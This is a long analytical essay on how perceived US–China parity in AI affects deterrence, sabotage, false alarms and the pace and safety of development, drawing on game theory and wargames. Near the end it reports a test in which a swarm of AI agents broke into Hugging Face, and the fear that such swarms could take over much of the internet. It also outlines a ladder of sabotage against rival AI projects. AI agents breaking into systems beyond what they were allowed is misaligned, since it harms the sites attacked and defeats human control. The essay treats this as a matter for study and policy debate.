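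Officials who claim a lead can present it as the result of their own policies. When Lutnick announced the 2025 results, which his own department had produced, he thanked Trump's AI Action Plan. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials of the testing centre would move to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Kratsios had publicly accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model. A White House official said the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move would place people who measure the gap under officials who use the measurements in political arguments, though nothing public suggests that anyone has altered a result.

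These interests don't make any particular estimate wrong, and many people who talk about a race sincerely believe in it. Transformer is itself connected to the debate, because its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organisations that, by the investigation's account, helped shape the export controls. Transformer discloses this in the article and criticises the funder's side along with the others.

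Advice that stays the same whatever the evidence is a warning sign. Supporters of export controls, for example, can treat a wide gap as proof that the controls work and a narrow one as proof that they need tightening. Sacks has described the American lead as only six to nine months, so that every month counts, and he said in 2025 that R1 showed Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's AI order. Readers can learn more by asking what size of gap would change an advocate's mind than by looking at the size the advocate quotes.

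### How the gap looks from China

Chinese experts who speak in public tend to describe a small gap. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind in large models before DeepSeek emerged. He said the gap has since narrowed to two or three months, or about one generation of models. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, the institute that tests models for the industry ministry, called Chinese models "broadly comparable" with leading foreign ones in basic capabilities and sometimes better in Chinese.

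Both men put China closer to the frontier than the American and British tests do. China Daily is a state-owned newspaper for foreign readers, and the article also reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3%, the smallest in circulation. Zhang put the gap before DeepSeek emerged at two to three years, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that the lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. R1 may have changed beliefs in Beijing as much as in Washington, where many people had also assumed that the United States was years ahead.

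China's Ministry of State Security is responsible for countering foreign threats, so it has reason to stress how strong American AI is. On 13 September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI that mentioned Claude and GPT by name. According to ABC News, he gave them as examples of how AI could make it easier to find security flaws and turn them into weapons, and warned that certain nations and groups could now "execute complex hacking tasks". He did not say whether China had comparable systems. His warning is consistent with the British and American tests, in which K3 trailed furthest at hacking. It also resembles the reaction to Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, which some people in China called a "reverse DeepSeek".

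Chen and Zhang can both be right, because a country can be a few months behind on average and still be exposed to a rival's best hacking model during those months. Three public statements are a very small sample of elite opinion, and officials may say something different in private.

Chinese leaders may be judging the contest by what AI can do for their country rather than by who has the most advanced models. Transformer notes that the government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The economic planning commission, writing in the People's Daily, compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, thinks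 the Communist Party asks what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time.

Published plans are imperfect evidence, since a government with a secret AGI project would be unlikely to announce it. But Transformer also finds no concerted state effort to pool China's compute, which a large project would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they are pursuing AGI, though with far less money than their US competitors. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

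Officials who accept the same test scores could still disagree about whether the United States or China is winning. One who thinks of AI as a technology like electricity could consider China level, or even ahead, because its factories use AI widely, and worry little that its best model is six months behind. An American official who expects the first country to build AGI to gain lasting dominance could find a six-month lead alarmingly short.

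American statements also affect the debate inside China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this opening made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

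## How perceived parity affects deterrence

A government deters a rival by convincing it that an attack would do it more harm than good. Whether the rival believes this depends partly on how it judges the balance of capabilities. Some Chinese experts put the AI gap at two or three months, while some American officials put it at six or eight. Political scientists have a simple model of when such a disagreement becomes dangerous.

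### The bargaining model of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so some peaceful division of what they are disputing should leave both better off than fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents them from agreeing on one.

Suppose two countries, Arden and Brell, dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.05 by fighting. If Arden thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 from a war and will accept nothing less in negotiations. If Brell also puts its chance at 60%, it too will demand 0.55. The demands add up to 1.10, so no division satisfies both. If Brell instead puts its chance at 45%, it will settle for 0.40, and any division that gives Arden between 0.55 and 0.60 is better for both than war.

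In general, a peaceful division exists if

p_A + p_B − 1 ≤ c_A + c_B.

Here p_A and p_B are each side's estimate of its own chance of victory, and c_A and c_B are the costs each side expects from fighting. The table applies the rule to several pairs of beliefs, with each side's costs set at 0.05.

| Arden's estimate of its own chance | Brell's estimate of its own chance | Sum of their minimum demands | Can they agree? |
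|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1.10 | No |
| 60% | 45% | 0.95 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 70% | 50% | 1.10 | No |

The rule does not include the true balance of power. The two countries can agree if both believe they are level, even if both are wrong, or if both believe that Arden is far ahead. Perceived parity is most dangerous when Brell believes they are level and Arden does not, as the last row shows.

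Fearon argued that two rational governments can disagree about their odds in a war because each has private information and a reason to hide or exaggerate it. One of his examples is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian commanders were almost sure of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian view by explaining its plans, because the Russians might not have believed the explanation, and if they had, they could have prepared for the attack.

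AI could give both sides more secrets of this kind. Rendall and colleagues warn that one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. Suppose Arden and Brell agree that each has a 50% chance of winning. Each then secretly gains access to the other's military computers and thinks its own chance has risen to 60%, so no agreement is acceptable to both. Neither can reveal its access to persuade the other, because the other would then shut it out.

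The public disagreement about released models is probably too small to do this by itself. Nobody has a method for converting months of lag into chances of victory. If a lead of three to six months means almost nothing militarily, as The Cipher Brief argues, a dispute over whether the gap is two months or eight should barely affect either side's odds. Unreleased models and closed military systems leave more room for incompatible beliefs. A chapter by Sarah Kreps, summarised in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), attributes most of the danger to the long period of technological ambiguity before AGI arrives, because that ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely.

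The more two states expect to lose by fighting, the more they can disagree about who would win and still reach a deal. If Arden and Brell each expected to lose only 1% of the prize's value, perhaps because they would fight with hacking tools instead of armies, they couldn't reach a deal if their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 102%. If each expected to lose half the prize's value, they could still find a division even if both were certain of winning. This is one reason to expect nuclear-armed states to avoid open war over uncertain AI capabilities, and to worry more about actions that are less damaging but could escalate.

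### Whether equality keeps the peace

Balance-of-power theorists think rough equality deters war because neither side can count on winning. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler instead argued for power-transition theory, which holds that a clearly dominant state rarely has to fight, because weaker states know they would lose, and that the risk of war rises when a dissatisfied challenger catches up. Among the rival great powers they studied from the 1860s onwards, wars broke out only where one side was overtaking the other, and then in only about half the cases. Most of that evidence comes from a few large conflicts, including both world wars, so it cannot support precise predictions.

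Fearon's model supports neither theory, because the room for agreement between Arden and Brell is 0.10 whether they agree that the odds are 50–50 or 90–10. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), Robert Powell found that war is least likely when the existing division of benefits matches the distribution of power, whether or not power is equal.

Suppose Arden currently gets 0.8 of the prize and Brell gets 0.2. If Brell has a 20% chance of winning a war, it expects 0.15 from fighting and is better off keeping its current share. If its chance rises to 50%, it expects 0.45 and has a strong reason to demand more. Arden can still avoid war by offering Brell a larger share, but it may offer too little because it does not know exactly how much a war would hurt Brell. An equal division can be just as unstable. If Arden had an 80% chance of winning but only half the prize, it would demand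 more.

The benefits in dispute between the United States and China would include access to advanced chips, foreign markets, influence over technical standards and, most dangerously, control of Taiwan. If Chinese leaders came to believe they had reached parity while American rules still denied them the best chips, Powell's result implies that they would press harder for a change. American officials who still thought their country was well ahead would see little reason to give way. The same belief would cause less trouble in a country that already had as much as it thought its power could win.

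### Leads that are closing or about to become permanent

Two states can agree on the present balance and still fight because one expects it to change. In another invented case, the prize yields 1 a year for ten years, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.5. Arden has a 70% chance of winning today, so it expects 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 from fighting now, but it expects its chance to fall to 50% within a year. Brell could then expect 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 from a war over the remaining nine years, so it would accept no less than 4 in a settlement, leaving Arden at most 5. Even if Brell gave up everything this year, Arden would get no more than 6 from peace, so it does better by attacking now. If Arden expected its chance to fall only to 60%, it could get up to 6.9 from peace and would have no reason to attack.

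Brell can't solve the problem by promising to remain generous, because nothing would hold it to the promise once it was stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It gets worse when leaders expect a larger and faster shift, even if they are wrong. A leader who believed the July 2026 headlines that an eight-month lead had nearly vanished would have believed the shift was fast, but could only have guessed at its effect on any war.

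The follower can also have a preventive motive, if it fears that the leader is about to get too far ahead to catch. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their successors. It suggests that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year. If the follower is six months behind when the leader starts such a process, its lag may still be six months, but in that time the leader would make as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old rate. A follower that had been comfortable with a six-month lag might then think it had only weeks to act.

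Both governments could therefore feel pressure to act early, the leader because it expects to lose its lead and the follower because it expects the lead to become permanent. The two governments can hold these contradictory forecasts at the same time.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro examined how uncertainty affects such motives in *Known Unknowns* (2014). A large shift in power often begins with a decision to invest in weapons, and a rival can deter that investment by threatening to attack first. The threat is usually enough if each side can see what the other is building. If they can't, a state may try to arm in secret, and its rival may attack a weapons programme that does not exist. Debs and Monteiro used the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example of this mistake. Their argument applies well to AI, because a secret change in training methods is much harder to detect than a uranium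 plant.

Some past proposals for preventive attack were never carried out. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union still built its arsenal, and China tested a bomb in 1964 without an American attack.

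Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect similar restraint over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project. The United States and China also seem unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk if a rival's systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They also warn that an AI race would raise the danger in any crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

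Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, worries more about the belief itself. If Washington or Beijing thinks the other is close to superintelligence, he argues, it may fear economic, technological and military subjugation, and great powers have sometimes responded to such fears with preventive war. His colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the armed forces, make a related point in its podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026). Karl Mueller says that seeing AI as a winner-takes-all race distracts governments from stabilising it, and David Frelinger describes fears about the consequences of AGI as partly "self-induced".

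*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make a rival's breakthrough less frightening by strengthening its own AI industry against disruption and preparing defences against new AI-enabled weapons. In the example of Arden and Brell, this would reduce the fall that Arden expects from 20 points to 10, which removes its reason to attack. The approach requires no agreement with a rival and no accurate estimate of the gap. Its weakness is that a state cannot prepare defences against weapons it has not thought of.

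### The belief that AI can find submarines and missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after a surprise attack. States protect that ability by hiding some of their weapons, mostly in submarines and on mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways advanced AI might expose or defeat these weapons. It might locate the submarines and mobile launchers, or guide a missile defence good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

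Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned in a 2018 RAND report, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, that AI designed to find an adversary's nuclear missiles could be destabilising even if it did not work. A government that believes a rival can find its missiles may build more of them, disperse them in a crisis, let junior commanders launch them, or plan to fire as soon as its radars indicate an attack. Each step makes an accident or a misunderstanding more dangerous. The rival may know that its AI cannot find the missiles, but it would have trouble proving this and might prefer to leave its adversary worried.

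Fearon takes the opposite view in a 2025 chapter cited by Rendall and colleagues. He argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to disarm a nuclear state, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. A disarming strike has to be nearly perfect. Suppose a country has 12 submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 12 is about 28%. Against 100 mobile launchers, an attacker with a 99% success rate on each would still miss at least one about 63% of the time. The defender can also lower those success rates by using decoys or moving its launchers more often.

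Delaney's paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also describes practical obstacles to disabling a state's nuclear forces. A state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks to protect them from hackers. Tiny drones that jam missile launchers are unlikely to reach every launcher, so dozens of warheads might remain for retaliation.

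These arguments are good reasons for an attacker to hold back, but they don't fully reassure a defender. An attacker needs to be almost certain of success, whereas a defender may start moving missiles on a modest suspicion. The success rates may also depend on each other, because one discovery about how submarines disturb the water could expose all 12 at once. Rendall and colleagues accept that the fear of a first strike may be unfounded, but think it could still make states quick to fire in a crisis.

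Perceived parity is probably calming in this case. A government that thinks its AI is as good as its rival's has less reason to suspect that the rival has solved a problem its own scientists cannot solve. The belief that the rival has moved far ahead in secret is more worrying.

### Sabotage deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI argue that the great powers already deter one another from seeking AI dominance, because any of them could disable another's project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

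For the threat to work, each government must see enough of the other's projects to know when one has become dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying can provide much of this information. They say an intruder at most AI companies would need only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. Spies would also have to tell a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one that answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on inspections to make that distinction.

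The threshold for an attack is much less definite. A state should expect sabotage, they write, if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. The rival may fear that the project will succeed and give its owner lasting dominance, or that the owner will lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Because the rival's belief triggers the attack, a project's managers can cross the threshold without knowing it.

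The proposed responses form a ladder.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and getting into their phones and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
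| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert steps to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and think physical attacks would rarely be necessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They propose building large data centres far from cities to limit the harm from any attack.

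The motive for sabotage depends heavily on how large the rivals think the gap in AI capabilities is. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to refuse to accept a large disadvantage. Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that the size of the gap matters more than who crosses a given threshold first. If Chinese systems remain nearly as good as American ones, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. A government that expects to copy each advance within months can wait without falling far behind. US measures to preserve its lead, such as chip controls and defences against distillation, could make China less confident of keeping up and so strengthen its motive for sabotage, although they also leave China with less powerful systems to use in any conflict.

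Delaney breaks the theory into three claims, for the case in which the United States leads: China expects a near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China then takes action that delays American development by at least six months, and the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. He gives the first claim a probability of about 70%, and each of the others about 60% if the earlier ones hold, for a combined probability of about 25%. Lowering all three estimates by ten points would give 15%, and raising them by ten points would give 39%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a theory can look plausible at every step and still be more likely to fail than to hold.

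Many critics have objected to the missing threshold. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but an AI project becomes more dangerous gradually, so the leader could add computing power in small steps and never give its rival a clear moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja have published a reply to critics, and Delaney surveys objections and answers from both sides of the debate. One answer is that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia does not know which flight into a NATO country's airspace would get an aircraft shot down, but it is probably more cautious than it would be if no country ever shot one down. Another answer is that a state can show its limits by starting with minor sabotage and leaving time for negotiation before doing anything worse.

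Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often behave unpredictably, which makes sabotage hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault. They consider this an advantage of covert attacks, but it conflicts with using minor sabotage as a signal. Engineers who blame a software bug will restart the run, and their government will not learn that it has crossed another state's limit. An attack must be recognisable to work as a warning, but this also makes it more likely to provoke retaliation.

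A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, raises a more basic objection. It argues that if the first state to develop AGI gains permanent supremacy, the logic of mutual destruction no longer holds and each side has a reason to act first. That follows if the first state would gain total supremacy and its rivals could not interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues hold nearly the same view of what the first state would gain, but think rivals can interfere. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a rival could detect and disable the leading project in time.

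RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives another reason for doubt. It models the American–Chinese contest as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth in the model, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other, whereas under MAIM sabotage is supposed to remain mostly a threat. The model becomes less stable when it includes "wonder weapons", pre-emptive strikes or repeated play, even though repetition often helps players cooperate in games of this kind. The model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether leaders in Washington and Beijing see the payoffs that way.

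### How many alarms would be real

MAIM would require governments to act on imperfect warnings. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible errors. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was making a bid for superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model design and fail to react to a real bid.

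Suppose analysts review a rival's activities 1,000 times, and 50 of those cases are real bids for dominance. Their methods detect 90% of the real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the harmless cases. They will detect 45 real bids and raise 95 false alarms from the 950 harmless cases, so only about a third of the 140 alarms will be real.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how likely a bid for dominance was beforehand, and perceived parity affects how likely officials think one is. An official who thinks the rival is years behind may consider a bid very unlikely, while one who thinks the rival is level may consider it quite possible. The table shows how the same alarm would look to officials with different starting beliefs.

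| Belief in a bid before the alarm | Belief after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 69% |

Two advisers could therefore agree about the quality of the intelligence and still disagree about whether to attack. Officials who wrongly believed in parity would find a false alarm more convincing, and they could dismiss a real alarm if they wrongly believed in a long lead.

More evidence helps if it comes from an independent source. A second, independent alarm with the same error rates would raise the chance that the alarm is real from 32% to 81%. It would add almost nothing if both reports came from the same informant, or if satellite analysts and spies had both noticed the same shipment of chips. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would help about as much, raising the chance to 83%.

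Even officials who understand these odds might attack. If they think ignoring a real bid would be three times as bad as attacking a harmless project, they would favor attacking whenever the chance of a real bid exceeds 25%. They would then act on a single alarm, and two-thirds of their attacks would be mistakes. Groves could treat a German bomb as real because this only led him to build his own. Officials who applied the same caution to sabotage would damage a nuclear power's project.

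The risk of a false alarm also grows with repeated reviews. If the rival is doing nothing dangerous and analysts review it every three months, a 10% error rate gives a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If two governments review each other this often, the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm is 57%. These figures treat each review as independent, so they are too high if analysts learn to recognise the harmless activity that misled them before.

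The real error rates are unknown, and AI Frontiers gives several reasons to expect them to be high. Chips and data centres can be poor guides to progress, as R1 showed. A breakthrough could also happen faster than spies could report it, or in one of a dozen laboratories spread over many sites. The side being watched might mistake monitoring for theft, since access that reveals its progress also exposes its methods.

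A state that feared sabotage would have a reason to look weaker than it was, whereas Khrushchev exaggerated his missile strength. Such a state would want its rivals to underestimate its best project until it was too late to stop it. Analysts would therefore have to consider that evidence of weakness might be false, not only discount the state's boasts.

AI may cause false alarms when intelligence agencies use it. Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يختبر أمن العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*, an article in an Emirati newspaper, relays an account from the American magazine The National Interest that an AI-assisted intelligence report in late September 2026 wrongly claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material linked to nuclear weapons. American forces reportedly prepared to intercept the ship, but senior officials discovered the error in time. The account is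 second-hand and should carry limited weight.

### What players do in simulated crises

No government is known to have attacked a rival's leading AI project to stop that rival from gaining dominance, so researchers use games to study how officials might behave. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the most relevant experiment in early 2023 and described it in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally against Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival.

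The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same account of the crisis and the military balance. One group also knew how far Purple State had built AI into its armed forces and government, and that the two sides were evenly matched in this. The other group did not know the extent of Purple State's AI capabilities. The researchers fixed Purple State's moves in advance, so both groups faced the same escalation over three rounds, from a political crisis through limited missile strikes to large conventional attacks.

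In the opening round, players chose from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses. The groups' average level of escalation did not differ significantly, but the informed group made ten choices at the mildest of six levels and the uninformed group made four. Third-level responses made up 36% of the informed group's choices and 60% of the uninformed group's. CSIS interprets these firmer moves as attempts to test what the rival could do.

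The groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation in the later rounds. But after the large conventional attacks, players who did not know Purple State's AI capabilities chose significantly more aggressive military responses, though they avoided nuclear weapons. Some argued that Green State should "escalate to de-escalate", using a stronger strike to make up for what it did not know.

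This result supports Fearon's emphasis on information only modestly. CSIS made about six comparisons between the groups, and only this one showed a clear difference. If it used the usual 5% threshold for each, there was roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would look significant by chance. The informed players also knew that the sides were balanced, so the game cannot separate the effect of having information from the effect of knowing about parity. A third group that knew Purple State was ahead might have been more aggressive than either group. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, including some from outside the United States, and more variations in AI capability. The game also treated AI as a military tool, so it did not test how leaders would react to a rival on the verge of superintelligence.

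In Intelligence Rising, a game that comes closer to that question, teams usually represent governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the game's developers' finding that governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. This is consistent with a follower having a preventive motive. But the finding doesn't specify how often this happens, and players who come to explore an AI race may behave more dramatically than officials whose own cities are at risk.

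RAND has designed two games on AGI. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one in which national leaders must absorb the technology while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The other, Breakwater, deals directly with preventive attack. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the game is meant to show when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take. The second question bears on perceived parity, because a player who expects AGI next year should fear a six-month gap more than one who expects it in 2045. RAND presents its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they can guide further testing but cannot yet be used to estimate how likely an attack would be.

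Some researchers now use AI systems as players, which makes it much cheaper to repeat a game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes one such game about a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Its answer to the question in the title is "We Don't Know". Even a reliable answer would apply first to the AI players, and researchers would still have to show that human leaders behave the same way.

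## How perceived parity affects the pace of development

A government that believes a rival has caught up can threaten or attack it, or try to develop AI faster. Companies can also speed up, by spending more on research or less time on safety. Economists have studied the extra spending since the 1980s, in models of firms racing for a patent. A 2013 model covers the reduced time spent on safety.

### Effort in a close race

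Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled two competitors who do not know when their research will succeed and who react to each other during the race. In their model, both work harder as the gap narrows, and the leader works harder than the follower. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, had reached much the same results for a two-stage race.

A hypothetical race shows why the gap between rivals matters. Arden and Brell each need two more breakthroughs to win, and each breakthrough is equally likely to come from either of them. Whoever makes the next one will have a 75% chance of winning, and the other will have 25%, a difference of 50 percentage points. If Arden needed only one more and Brell needed three, Arden's chance would start at 87.5%. It would rise to 100% if Arden made the next breakthrough and fall to 75% if Brell did, a difference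 of only 25 points.

The leader works harder because it has more to lose from a close contest. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and Arden needs one more step to win it. If Brell takes the next step instead, the two will be level, and each will spend 30 fighting for an even chance of the prize. Being level is therefore worth 50 − 30 = 20. Taking the next step makes a difference of 80 to Arden, which gets 100 instead of 20, but only 20 to Brell, which gets 20 instead of nothing.

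Laboratory experiments only partly support the theory. Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model in *Racing with uncertainty* and found that investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind. Kassab and Xie (2025) paired players at random, starting some pairs level and others with one player ahead. Average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers, as the theory predicts. Players also invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over between them. If AI developers behave similarly, distillation could speed up the race as well as narrow the gap.

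Kassab and Xie's players knew both sides' exact positions, but governments and companies have to act on estimates of them. A leader that wrongly believes its rival is level can therefore be expected to work as hard as it would if the two really were level.

### Capability, safety and enmity

More effort is not dangerous in itself. The danger comes if developers also go faster by taking fewer precautions, which is the subject of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance assigns to it, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

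c − s,

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

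Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capability. Arden is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To win, Brell must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it a chance of success of about *s* − Δ. If it lets Arden win, Arden succeeds with probability *s*, and Brell values that success at 1 − *e*. Brell will hold back as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

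The most safety Arden can choose without Brell undercutting it is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Arden's lead | Disaster at enmity 1 | Disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0 (parity) | 100% | 100% |

At parity, each team can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. Reducing enmity does not help unless it falls to zero. Both teams end up worse off than if they had kept to complete safety and left the winner to chance. Even at full enmity, each would then have had a 50% chance of a success it valued at 1.

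### Why more information raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know nobody's, including their own. The second case is plausible because a laboratory may know its staff and budget and still have little idea how hard the remaining problems are.

The results depend on how widely capabilities vary. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a limit, μ (mu). If μ is large, skill usually decides the race and cutting safety gains little. If μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilful one. For two teams, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

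| Enmity | μ | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks to compensate, and a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to choose a lower safety level than that rival. A team that knows neither has to choose a safety level that suits the average case. Either of the other two settings can be the safer one. When teams know only their own capability (private knowledge), the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone knows every team's capability (public knowledge), the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. Both situations become rarer as μ grows, but the chance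 that all teams are weak falls faster than the chance of a close runner-up, so private knowledge is safer when capabilities vary widely. But with low enmity and a small μ, public knowledge is safer, as the third row shows.

All of this assumes that the teams' information is correct. Armstrong and colleagues do not apply the leader's rule to mistaken beliefs, but it can be extended to them. At full enmity, a team with a real lead of 0.8 that believes its lead is only 0.2 will choose a safety level of 0.2. It would also have won with a safety level of 0.8, so in this model, falsely perceiving near parity raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80% and gains the team nothing.

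If Arden makes the opposite mistake and overestimates its lead, it can lose the race but also make disaster less likely. If its lead is 0.2 but it believes the lead is 0.8, Arden will choose a safety level of 0.8. Brell, if it knows the truth, can then win with a safety level just under 0.6. The chance of disaster is then a little over 40%, half what it would have been if Arden had known how close Brell was.

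These results depend on several assumptions. The model assumes that safety and speed trade off one for one, so being more careful always slows a team down. It also assumes that only the first AI matters and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. The teams cannot make binding agreements, and they cannot work harder to extend their lead, as Harris and Vickers's competitors can, because chance fixes their capabilities at the start. Nobody can say whether a lead of seven months corresponds to a Δ of 0.8 or 0.02. The model explains well why a close race might be dangerous, but a government can't use it to work out how dangerous the present race is.

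### The lead as a budget for slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive made a similar argument about the real contest in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 (Amodei, 2026). He called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during a test in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

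Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says that pacing does not mean halting training.

In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If they slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

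Suppose American developers have a seven-month lead and Chinese developers carry on at full speed. If the American developers stopped completely, their lead would last seven months. At half speed it would last 14 months, in which time they would do seven months' work. Either way, using up the lead would delay them by seven months. The total delay can't exceed the lead, so a gentler slowdown only spreads it over a longer period.

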